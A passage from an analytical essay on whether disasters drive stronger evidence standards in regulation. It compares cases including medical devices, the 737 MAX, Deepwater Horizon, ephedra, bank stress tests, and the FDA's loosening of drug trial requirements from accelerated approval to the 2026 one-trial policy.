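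But the EU began requiring approval in 1990, six years before the announcement and before anyone sold a modified crop there, so mad cow disease cannot explain the original requirement. Opposition also did not track exposure to the disease. Austria did not find its first infected cow until December 2001, yet it banned a modified maize in February 1997, and two months later more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering. Britain had by far the most cases, but its government was not among the five that announced in June 1999 that they would block new approvals. This comparison does not rule out an effect, since Austrians read about British beef too. Environmental groups were also campaigning hard, and shoppers saw little benefit in crops designed to save farmers money.

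Mad cow disease probably made an already strict system slower and stricter. If so, a disaster can trigger stronger standards in a field where it did no damage, so checking a product's own safety record is not enough to establish that the standard rose without a disaster.

### Whether small disasters explain the gradual cases

A defender of the catastrophe explanation could argue that all these laws were responses to smaller, more scattered disasters. Stolzer, Halford and Goglia, who write about aviation safety, attribute the 1926 law to growing public awareness of accidents. But if any injury counts as a disaster, the claim can never be wrong, because every widely used technology injures someone. Testing the claim requires naming the harm and what it changed. The claim is less plausible if reformers proposed the rule before the harm occurred, if legislators had ignored equally bad years,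 or if the rule would have done nothing to prevent the harm.

Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 179 accidents among traveling stunt pilots in 1923, with 85 people killed. That is not far short of the number who died from Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, but Congress passed no aviation safety law in 1923 or the next two years. It acted in 1926, when airlines had mail contracts to protect and the president wanted a bill. The accidents do not explain that timing, but they did give the industry a lasting reason to want inspection, because it would have had little use for official certificates if passengers had not been afraid.

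The chemical industry had suffered much larger accidents. A plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin in 1976, a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, and a warehouse fire near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986. An explosion at a fertilizer plant in Toulouse killed about 30 people in September 2001, seven months after the Commission published its plan for REACH. European governments responded to such accidents with rules on how companies run dangerous plants. REACH would have done little to prevent them, since the main failures were in handling and storing substances already known to be dangerous.

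Slow harm is a more plausible trigger for REACH than a chemical accident. The Commission's 2001 plan cited asbestos, which causes lung cancer, and benzene, which causes leukemia. These substances had killed far more Europeans than any chemical accident, and they showed what could happen when companies sold a material for decades before anyone understood its effects. Reformers might have struggled to pass REACH without these examples. But deaths spread over decades don't produce the sudden attention that the catastrophe explanation depends on. If they counted as disasters, that explanation would be very hard to distinguish from the gradual-pressure explanation.

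The EU's 1990 rule on modified organisms is a counterexample even to the weaker form of the objection, that legislators will not demand evidence about a product until it has hurt somebody. Biologists had given the warnings, and in the 1970s they had paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments until they could agree on precautions.

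## Disasters that changed little, and how to count the cases fairly

REACH and the aviation law of 1926 are evidence that a standard can rise without a disaster. A list of disasters followed by laws cannot show whether a disaster is enough to raise one, because it leaves out disasters that changed little. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Recalibrating risk* that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to no significant regulatory change. They also note that the 1990 American program to reduce acid rain followed no crisis, so such a list would leave it out too.

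### Why such a list misleads

Suppose a historian follows 50 industries for ten years. Twenty of them have a disaster, and eight of those adopt stronger evidence standards. Of the 30 industries without a disaster, three do. The rates are 40% and 10%, so disasters seem to matter, even though most are not followed by stronger standards. Now suppose that 12 of the 30 industries without a disaster had adopted stronger standards. Both rates would be 40%, and disasters would seem to make no difference. The same eight disasters would be followed by stronger standards in both cases, so a list of them alone could not show whether disasters matter.

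Industries with frequent accidents pose another problem, because almost any law will come soon after one. If serious accidents happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one is 63% in the two years before any given law and 92% in the five years before it. Campaigners will mention the latest accident in their speeches, so historians will find written evidence of a link whether or not the accident changed any votes.

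*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), the most thorough recent project on the subject, presents ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses range from cosmetic gestures to reorganized agencies and tighter standards. The editors wanted to know how crises change regulation, not whether they do, so they sensibly chose cases in which some change typically followed the crisis. As they acknowledge, this means that these cases, too, cannot show how often a disaster leads to reform.

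Five other cases give a more mixed picture.

### The Dalkon Shield and the device law of 1976

In May 1962 President Kennedy sent Congress a bill that would have applied the whole system of new-drug approval to medical devices. Peter Barton Hutt, a former chief counsel of the FDA, writes in the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010) that Congress needed to respond to thalidomide, so it concentrated on the drug bill and said it would deal with devices the following year, but doing so took 14 years. Thalidomide therefore seems to have delayed device reform while it helped drug reform.

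In the meantime, the FDA had to go to court to remove dangerous devices. It spent five years and about half a million dollars getting rid of the Relaxicisor, a weight-loss machine that sent electric shocks through the muscles, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975). In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory disc for testing antibiotics counted as a drug, although it never touched a patient. After that, the FDA could demand drug-style approval for some devices, which gave manufacturers a reason to want a separate device law. The next year a government committee under Theodore Cooper reported finding about 10,000 device injuries in the scientific literature, 731 of them fatal. Heart valves were involved in 512 of the deaths. The committee proposed dividing devices into three classes by how much regulation they needed.

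Accounts differ on which disaster then moved Congress. O'Reilly (2019), in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, stresses the 1973 failure of General Electric pacemakers, which killed heart patients in Florida, the home state of the congressman who led the work on the House bill. O'Reilly was a junior negotiator for the device industry at the time. Tarver (2026), the current head of the FDA's device center, instead mentions the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*. About two million American women had used it before its dangers, including severe infections, became widely known.

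The Senate held a hearing on the Dalkon Shield in January 1975, but it had already passed an identical bill in February 1974, so its proposals did not come from that hearing. A House subcommittee had examined contraceptives of this kind in 1973, which may have helped the 1974 vote. The disasters probably affected when the law passed more than what it contained, since Cooper's three classes survived into the final text.

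Before 1976, most device makers did not have to show anything before sale. A law passed that year required makers of the riskiest devices to get the FDA's approval, while others only had to notify the agency 90 days before selling. But a new device could also avoid approval if it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale when the law passed. For example, a company that wanted to sell a new artificial hip in 1985 could compare it with one from 1980, whose maker had compared it with one from 1975 that the FDA had never tested or reviewed. The Institute of Medicine's *Key Medical-Device Legislative and Regulatory Actions* (2011) concludes that Congress designed this route to evaluate similarity, not safety and effectiveness. From 1976 to 2009, the FDA rejected 1% to 4% of companies' claims of equivalence each year.

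Even high-risk devices could use the route if they resembled older ones, until the FDA issued a rule requiring approval for that type of device. As of April 2011, the agency had not finished issuing those rules. Witnesses at the 1975 hearing, including the FDA's commissioner, testified that the Senate bill would have prevented many of the Dalkon Shield deaths. It is less clear that the law Congress passed would have, because the maker could have argued that its product was equivalent to earlier contraceptive devices.

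O'Reilly writes that the negotiators meant the similarity route to be temporary. The industry wanted above all to avoid the drug approval process, and it expected the FDA to place most new devices in their proper class through frequent, quick petitions. But the agency lacked the staff, and ruling that a device was equivalent took much less work than reviewing or reclassifying it.

### The 737 MAX and the certification law of 2020

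Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. American Machinist's *FAA Implementing New Jet Certification Standards* reports that 346 people died. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond correctly within seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

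Congress had been encouraging more delegation. A law signed 24 days before the first MAX crash told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes how Congress changed direction during the MAX's 20-month grounding. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that repealed two of the 2018 provisions. Of the five cases, this is the clearest evidence of a disaster causing legislators to reverse course.

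The U.S. Congress's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) changed what evidence manufacturers must provide and who checks it. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, including how the system can fail. When they significantly change an existing design, they must assess how failures would affect the whole airplane, using realistic pilot response times, and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. The FAA may not delegate the review of a critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about human behavior. The House Transportation Committee Democrats' summary of the law, also titled *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), adds that the FAA must approve each new person a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf.

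But manufacturers' employees still do much of the certifying. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* says the law "does not change the basic framework for certification".

Work on some of the reforms also began before the crashes. Since the 1990s, working groups advising the FAA had studied how manufacturers should assess the risk of undetected failures, and in May 2010 one of them recommended a consistent set of requirements. European regulators had adopted some of the earlier recommendations in 2003. The American rule took effect in September 2024, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* presents that rule as partly a response to the certification law, so the crashes may have helped finish work that had moved slowly for decades.

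Congress later softened a requirement in the 2020 law that would have barred the FAA, starting in December 2022, from certifying any new airliner without a modern system for alerting pilots to failures. Boeing was still waiting for approval of two MAX models that lacked one. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that Congress limited the ban to designs submitted on or after December 27, 2020, which exempted both models. In exchange, Congress required two improvements on every MAX: an additional check on the angle between the wing and the airflow, and a way to silence false warnings.

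### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The government estimated that 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. Before the explosion, the crew ran a test that no federal rule required, lowering the pressure in the well to see whether the cement would keep oil and gas out. They misread the result and concluded that the well was sealed.

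In July the House of Representatives passed a broad bill on offshore drilling by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a presentation from the project that became *Policy Shock*, Balleisen (2014) asks whether Deepwater Horizon was a case of "limited/cosmetic change". It probably was, if the measure is major legislation on drilling safety.

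But the Interior Department used powers it already had to strengthen the evidence standard. A rule of October 2010 made the pressure test compulsory. It also required a professional engineer to certify the plan for lining and cementing a well, and an independent party to verify that the emergency valve on the seabed could cut through the drill pipe at the highest pressure the operator expected. A second rule, which the department had proposed in June 2009, ten months before the explosion, required companies to run formal safety management programs. A researcher who counted only acts of Congress would miss both rules, even though the disaster probably determined what the first required and when the second was issued.

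### Ephedra

American companies sold ephedra, a herb that contains the stimulant ephedrine, for weight loss and athletic performance. A 1994 law let companies sell dietary supplements made from familiar ingredients without proving that they were safe. To remove one from the market, the FDA had to show that it presented a "significant or unreasonable risk".

The FDA proposed limits on ephedra doses in 1997 but withdrew most of the proposal three years later, after government auditors criticized the evidence behind it. In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died of heatstroke during spring training. By then the FDA had received reports linking the herb to many other deaths, and newspapers commonly put the total at about 155. Such reports cannot prove that ephedra caused any particular death, but the total was higher than the death toll from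 Elixir Sulfanilamide. The FDA's ban took effect in April 2004.

Companies selling other supplements did not have to do any new testing. Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill in 2003 that would have made companies prove stimulant supplements were safe before selling them, but Congress did not pass it. In 2006 it instead required companies to report serious harm to the FDA. The disaster led to the removal of one product and a better warning system, but the government still had to prove that other supplements were unsafe.

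### Bank stress tests

A stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose in an imagined crisis, such as a recession with falling house prices. Large banks ran them before 2008, usually with scenarios they chose themselves. A federal regulator also tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guaranteed or owned much of the country's mortgage debt. The regulator based the credit losses in its test on some of the worst regional mortgage losses of the 1980s. Both companies were still passing in early 2008, and the government had to take them over that September. American house prices fell by more than a quarter from their peak, far more than the test had assumed.

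Brundage and colleagues, who want outside audits of AI companies, cite the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. The banks' own tests fit that description, but the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac does not, because a regulator designed it. Its main weakness was that its scenario was too mild, and an independent examiner could just as easily have chosen the same one.

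In February 2009 regulators began testing the 19 largest banks together. Their harsher scenario included a further 22% fall in house prices that year. They published each bank's results in May and told ten banks to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required the Federal Reserve to test large banks every year. The Federal Reserve also began using the results to decide whether banks could pay dividends, which came close to approval regulation of those payments. The idea of a stress test existed before the crisis, but the crisis changed who chose the scenario, how severe it was and what happened when a bank failed the test.

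### Where the cases fall

| | Stronger evidence standard | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden, widely noticed disaster** | Drugs (1938, 1962); the riskiest new kinds of medical device (1976); offshore drilling (2010); bank stress tests (2009–2010); airliners (2020) | Most medical devices (1976); supplements other than ephedra (2003–2006) |
| **No such disaster** | Civil aircraft (1926); controlled trials for drugs (1970); modified organisms in Europe (1990); REACH (2006) | Medical devices (1962–1972); existing American chemicals (1976–2016) |

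Some placements are debatable. Counting laws would move Deepwater Horizon to the right, and counting only the standard for ephedra would move ephedra to the left. The device law appears twice because it required much more of a few products than of the rest.

The supplements case is enough to reject the claim that a disaster always strengthens testing across an industry. But the table cannot show how likely a disaster is to lead to reform, because it leaves out many cases. The bottom right cell should contain almost every industry in almost every year, and the top right cell should contain disasters that historians of regulation have had little reason to write about.

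### Why some disasters change more than others

Balleisen lists six things that make significant change more likely than cosmetic change:

- the government has already invested in reforms that opponents blocked
- the harm is severe
- there are recognizable victims and villains
- people see the crisis as relevant to themselves, because of where it happened or because they depend on similar technology or institutions
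- advocates have a persuasive story about what went wrong
- similar crises happen more than once

Prepared reforms helped in several of the five cases. Congress had device bills, the Interior Department had a draft rule on safety programs, the FAA had the 2010 recommendations, and regulators had models for testing banks. Ephedra also fits the pattern, since the FDA had a proposal ready for that one herb, but supporters of testing for all supplements had lost the argument in 1994. The MAX law is a partial exception because Congress had recently been trying to make certification faster.

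Severity alone is a poor guide to whether evidence standards will tighten. Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people and led to new tests within six months, while reports of far more deaths from ephedra did not lead to tests for other supplements. The environmental damage from the spill explains part of the difference. Wiener (2014), in slides from the same project, suggests that people also judge an event against the risk they are used to, so the same event can seem more scandalous in a safer society. By 2018 crashes of new airliners were rare, so two within five months were a shock. Deaths linked to a supplement came one at a time, and each victim might have had some other illness.

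All five cases had victims and a company or industry to blame, so this factor cannot explain the differences between them.

Closeness is more useful if it includes similarity of technology. The MAX crashes happened far from the United States, but American airlines flew the same airplane and the FAA had certified it. The supplement industry could argue that a stimulant herb was unlike a vitamin pill, which made the ban on ephedra look like a complete solution. Boeing could hardly argue that the problem was limited to one piece of software, because investigators had traced it to how the FAA and the company divided the certification work.

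That difference also affected which stories people found persuasive. A story about one bad product leads to a ban, while a story about a failure to check products leads to new tests. But a researcher who already knows which reform passed can easily call its supporters' story persuasive. To test this fairly, the researcher would have to judge persuasiveness from speeches and news reports written before the vote.

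The 737 MAX fits well with the idea that rules change after repeated failures. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault but let the airplane keep flying, and Congress began to rewrite the certification rules only after the second. The medical device law followed both the pacemaker failures and the Dalkon Shield. Deepwater Horizon is an exception, because the Interior Department acted after one explosion.

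Five cases are too few to show which of six factors caused reform. Even if every factor were unrelated to reform and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, there would be about a 17% chance that at least one of the six matched the outcomes of all five cases. In practice the chance is higher, because researchers have some freedom in deciding whether a story was persuasive or a crisis was close.

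### How long change took

| Case | First binding change | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | May 1976, about three years after the pacemaker failures | The FDA was still issuing approval rules for older types of high-risk device in 2011 |
| 737 MAX | December 2020, 26 months after the first crash | Airlines have until October 2029 to add the two safety improvements |
| Deepwater Horizon | October 2010, six months after the explosion | A broader rule on controlling wells came in April 2016 |
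| Ephedra | April 2004, 14 months after Bechler's death | Most other supplements still need no proof of safety before sale |
| Bank stress tests | February 2009, five months after the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The Federal Reserve issued detailed rules for the yearly tests in October 2012 |

The two fastest changes came from agencies using powers they already had. The FDA also had the power to ban ephedra, but it had to prove the danger first, and almost seven years passed between its first proposal and the ban. Where Congress had to pass a law, the first change took two or three years.

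Balleisen writes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because people need time to work out what happened and then write and apply the rules. After the MAX crashes, for example, the 2020 law gave the FAA until December 2023 to finish revising its rules on changes to existing designs, but Broderick reports in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency later aimed for the end of 2025. The FAA published a rule requiring manufacturers to have a formal system for finding and managing risks in April 2024, more than a year after the law's deadline for that rule (Federal Register, 2024). The requirement to base pilot response times on test data or similar analysis takes effect only after the FAA issues related regulations.

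The deadlines for the two safety improvements depended on when the FAA certified the largest model, the MAX 10. *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that certification came nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled the airplane. The approval, on October 20, 2026, triggered the new requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Newly built airplanes must have the improvements within a year and all others within three years, so the last airplanes may not get them until 11 years after the first crash.

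These delays make cases harder to count fairly. A researcher who allowed two years for a response would record no new law after the MAX crashes, while one who allowed 15 years would credit the crashes with rules that might have come anyway.

### What a larger study would need

There are few quantitative studies of disasters and regulation. Balleisen and colleagues cite one by the economist Matthew Kahn (2007) as evidence that crises do not always lead to regulation. Kahn examined votes in the House of Representatives on environmental bills after five disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He found little sign that representatives in general became more likely to support such bills. The clearest shift was among liberal members from the Northeast. If that pattern is typical, a disaster may do more to bring a bill to the floor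 or energize its existing supporters than to persuade its opponents. But Kahn chose famous disasters, and votes on environmental bills are only loosely related to what a company must prove about its product.

The five cases here cannot show how often disasters lead to stronger standards. Three of them led to substantially stronger standards, if Deepwater Horizon counts as a failure in Congress. Even in a random sample, three out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. These cases are not a random sample, because they are well known partly for what followed them. A better study would choose disasters by size before looking at any laws, for example by taking every airliner crash and drug withdrawal above a fixed number of deaths. It would then follow each one for the same number of years, alongside similar industries that had no disaster in that time.

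## Why evidence standards also fall

Since 1962, American law has required proof that new drugs work, but the FDA now accepts less proof than it once did. Companies used to need two well-controlled trials in most cases. In 2024, about two-thirds of new drugs reached the market on the basis of one trial, and in February 2026 two of the agency's leaders announced that a single trial would be the normal requirement. Patients, companies and officials loosened the requirement over almost four decades, starting with the AIDS epidemic, though Congress never repealed it.

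### AIDS activists and accelerated approval

In October 1988, activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters for faster testing and approval of AIDS drugs. About 1,500 people came, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*, and the David Wojnarowicz Foundation's *1988 October 11 ACT UP Holds Up FDA* reports 176 arrests. Some protesters lay on the ground with foam tombstones behind their heads, including one that read "I got the placebo."

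Deaths from delay usually go unnoticed, but the protesters used tombstones to blame the regulator directly. The epidemic had killed more than 62,000 Americans by the end of 1988, but it was too gradual to be a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The protest focused reporters' and officials' attention on one building on a single day.

A week later, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*, the FDA announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses after the second of the usual three phases of human trials. Officials probably didn't work out that policy in a week. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* dates the first formal concession to 1987, when the agency set up ways for patients to get experimental drugs outside trials. The activists also had unlikely allies in drug companies and in officials who wanted less regulation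 generally. The protest probably influenced the speed and extent of the FDA's changes more than whether the agency made them.

The FDA went further with its rule *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), which allowed approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure or other sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For AIDS drugs the surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. A trial can show a change in CD4 cells long before it can show fewer deaths. In exchange, the company had to run further trials to confirm that the drug benefited patients, and the FDA could withdraw it quickly if those trials did not show a benefit.

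The company still bore the burden of proof and needed a well-controlled trial before selling the drug. The rule relaxed what that trial had to measure and postponed proof of the real benefit until after launch. One critic told the agency that this "allows belief rather than evidence" to decide whether a drug works. The FDA replied that it had long approved blood pressure drugs because they lowered blood pressure, though it admitted that the evidence linking blood pressure to strokes was unusually good. It also acknowledged a recent failure, in which researchers had tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to save lives. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who didn't.

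CD4 counts soon proved unreliable too. A large trial published in 1993 tested AZT in infected people without symptoms. According to *Surrogate endpoints*, the drug changed their CD4 counts without affecting the progress of the disease or the number of deaths.

A lower standard was still easy to defend for people with advanced AIDS, who had little time left and few other treatments, because L was small compared with B. That argument is weaker for a disease that progresses slowly or already has a treatment.

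Congress had not asked for these changes. ACT UP argued that the FDA could meet many of its demands under existing law, as The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reported. The agency largely proved it right by reinterpreting the statute. Grossman (2016), in *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution*, calls this a permanent change in the country's "drug constitution." Edgar and Rothman (1990), in *New Rules for New Drugs*, thought at the time that a system built to minimize risk was becoming one meant to maximize innovation.

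The activists disagreed about whether it was right to limit dying people's access to experimental drugs so that trials could produce reliable results. Grossman argues that this ambivalence, which the wider public shared, helped the FDA keep its power over what reaches the market. An official who dealt with the activists recalled that they would take anything at first but later turned against drugs with more side effects and less benefit.

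### Why an approved drug is hard to remove

Accelerated approval works only if companies finish the later trials and the FDA acts on the results. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) examined several disputed cases and drew on interviews with 23 senior FDA officials. One case was the leukemia drug Mylotarg, which the agency approved in May 2000 without settling the design of the confirmatory trial. That trial began in 2004, and researchers stopped it early because patients were not benefiting and some had died from the treatment. The drug left the market in 2010. A lower dose later proved effective, and the FDA approved it in 2017.

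The FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer in 2008. The company promptly completed follow-up testing, but the FDA concluded that the evidence did not support this use. More than 400 patients, relatives and others wrote to the agency before a hostile public hearing. The commissioner withdrew the approval anyway, but one official remembered the episode as "Armageddon." Another told Herder that by the time a trial fails, "there's now a huge and vocal constituency for the product."

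Approval reverses the usual asymmetry. Thousands of patients can say that the regulator is taking their medicine away, while the people harmed by an ineffective drug, who lose money or miss out on a better treatment, are hard to identify. The default also reverses, because the drug stays on sale until the FDA acts.

In the first 25 years of the FDA's accelerated approval program, companies and the agency withdrew five of 93 approvals for cancers and blood diseases. Once critics began to scrutinize the program, companies withdrew 16 more uses in about two years. This suggests that some weak approvals had gone unchallenged, although the earlier rate may also have been low because most of the drugs worked.

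That scrutiny followed the June 2021 approval of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, which removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA had told its outside advisers that it would not rely on amyloid, and the advisers doubted that the drug worked. Patient groups then held a "listening session" with agency leaders, and a senior official reported hearing that patients would accept some uncertainty. When the FDA approved the drug, it accepted amyloid removal as a surrogate for slower mental decline. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year and had until 2030 to confirm a benefit.

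One of aducanumab's two large trials suggested that a high dose slowed decline, so Herder slightly overstates the case in writing that there was no clinical evidence that the drug treated the disease effectively. The other trial did not suggest a benefit, and Biogen had stopped both early because they seemed likely to fail. In 2024 the company gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial.

The controversy led Congress to raise the standard partway back. In December 2022 it required the FDA to set the terms of a confirmatory trial by the date of approval. It did not pass a stricter bill that would have automatically ended an accelerated approval after five years without confirmation. An embarrassing approval can therefore prompt tighter rules, as a poisoning can, although here Congress mostly limited its fixes to the program that had failed.

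Regulators approve some drugs without requiring any confirmatory trials. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of cancer drugs that received regular approval based on surrogate measures. The researchers worried that approving drugs this way "removes the safety net of confirmatory trials."

### Faster reviews, fewer trials

The fees that companies have paid since 1992 made reviews much quicker. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 within two years of the fee law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, as Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA approvals relying on weaker evidence, study finds* reports. A faster decision on the same file does not lower the evidence standard, but Herder argues that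 staff hurrying to meet the fee law's deadlines put off designing the trials that were supposed to follow approval.

In 1997 Congress also allowed the FDA to accept one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 encouraged the agency to use that flexibility and to rely more on surrogate endpoints and on data from ordinary medical care. The Act had wide support from both parties, according to *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*.

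In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (PLOS ONE, August 2026), Narayan, Irvin and colleagues tried to measure what happened next. They used FDA approval documents to count the trials behind each novel drug approval from 2016 to 2024. They also built a database of 6,763 studies linked to those drugs in a public registry, recording who paid for each study and how soon its results appeared. Most of those studies played no part in the approvals.

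In 2016, 59% of the drugs had three or more supporting trials. From 2017, the most common number was one, and by 2024, 69% of approvals had a single supporting trial and about 6% had three or more. The average fell from 3.41 trials to 1.39. The researchers found no sign that companies were replacing the missing late trials with small, early ones.

The headline result is probably right, because it is consistent with a separate count. AgencyIQ's *The majority of novel drugs approved by FDA* found that 33 of the 50 new drugs approved in 2024 had one pivotal trial, meaning a trial that serves as a main basis for approval. The details are less reliable. The 2024 percentages fit a sample of 36 drugs, although 50 were approved. Narayan and colleagues attribute a jump in the 2023 average, from 1.85 to 2.49 trials per drug, to one drug with nine trials, but among dozens of approvals a single drug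 could not have raised the average by more than about 0.2. Their main test for a trend also appears to treat each of the 6,763 studies as a separate observation, which overstates the certainty of the decline because the studies cover only a few hundred drugs.

The Cures Act cannot have started the decline. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, a study of 273 drugs and biologics, found that there were already fewer pivotal trials per approval in 2015–2017 than in 1995–1997. Narayan and colleagues cite a fall in the share of approvals with two pivotal trials, from about 81% to 53% over those years. They do not claim that the Act caused the later drop, since companies were also developing more drugs for cancers and rare diseases, where a second trial is often hard to run, and the pandemic disrupted trials and reviews.

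The study also found that industry's share of the linked studies rose from 45% to 80%. Part of that rise may be an artifact, because universities and hospitals had years to register their own studies of the 2016 drugs and almost no time for the 2024 ones. The study does not show that patients are worse off, and the researchers are still tracking safety warnings and withdrawals. One large trial that measures survival can also be more convincing than three small trials that don't measure it.

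### The one-trial default of 2026

Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced the new policy in the New England Journal of Medicine. Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad headed its center for vaccines and other biological products. They accepted that two trials greatly reduce the risk that a useless drug passes by luck. But they argued that this matters most when companies test substances with little idea of how they work, whereas researchers today often know how a drug works and can watch its effects in the body. They added that a poor comparison group or a badly chosen endpoint can spoil several trials as easily as one, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more carefully. A pivotal trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million, so dropping one would make drugs cheaper to develop.

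Prasad and Makary's argument for a lower approval threshold amounts to claiming that a larger share of the drugs entering trials are good and that a second trial is not worth requiring. Their example is imatinib, a leukemia drug approved in 2001 based on blood counts, whose effect later showed up in national death rates. They do not say how often drugs with an equally plausible mechanism fail. The heartbeat drugs and aducanumab also had equally plausible mechanisms.

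The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 is more demanding than the article. A company can qualify with one trial in two main ways. It can support the trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the agency generally expects to come from other well-controlled trials, such as those of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Or it can run one "highly persuasive" trial and support it with early-phase data. Such a trial should enroll a broad range of patients, measure an outcome like death or irreversible harm, and produce consistent results across secondary outcomes and types of patient. If scientists do not understand the disease or the drug well, the trial may have to meet a stricter statistical test.

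The draft lets officials recommend a second trial when the first has a particular weakness, although the company can propose a better single trial instead. It also acknowledges that two trials with different designs guard against unrecognized flaws as well as chance results, which Prasad and Makary did not mention. For severe diseases, especially rare ones without a treatment, the FDA may accept even weaker evidence, and the draft cites rules the agency issued in 1988 under pressure from AIDS activists. But one trial can now be enough for less serious diseases too, since seriousness is only one of the factors the agency weighs.

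Critics disagree about how much the policy changes. One cancer drug developer told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s (*FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills pointed out that Prasad and Makary predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence.

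The policy is also less settled than "default" implies. The draft is not binding, and by December 2026 both men had left their posts, as Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if they are "exceptionally compelling," and in September its leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default. Companies that want to sell in Europe may therefore keep running two trials.

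### The case against the 1962 law

Some economists would go much further than Prasad and Makary and abolish the effectiveness rule. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the 1962 law a bigger disaster than the drug that prompted it. They would keep safety review but consider proof of effectiveness slow, expensive and unnecessary, since doctors and patients find out for themselves whether a drug helps. More than one in five outpatient prescriptions is already for a use that the FDA has not approved.

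Their main evidence is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He projected how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and found that the actual number was 61% lower. He concluded that the missing drugs were not mostly useless, and that the law had reduced good and bad drugs alike, as an arbitrary quota would. The same year, William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, which had no effectiveness rule in the 1960s. Of the drugs available in only one of the two countries, nearly four times as many were available in Britain as in the United States.

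A decline measured against a projection from earlier years may have causes other than the law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas checked for this by comparing the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, as Britain's did, American regulation still roughly halved the productivity of research.

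Hooper and Henderson also blame the law for later increases in the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug, from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion by the early 2010s. This part of their case is weak because the effectiveness rule was in force throughout, and for much of that time the FDA was asking for fewer trials per drug.

The main reply is that doctors and patients are poor judges of whether a drug works. For example, they stayed loyal to Panalba and stilbestrol for a long time, and many other old drugs stayed on sale until the FDA's review removed them. Hooper and Henderson concede the problem when they write that if a patient recovers, "we still won't know that the drug was responsible." The same objection applies to Peltzman's view that the law kept out good drugs as often as bad ones, because he relied partly on how doctors' demand for new drugs held up over time.

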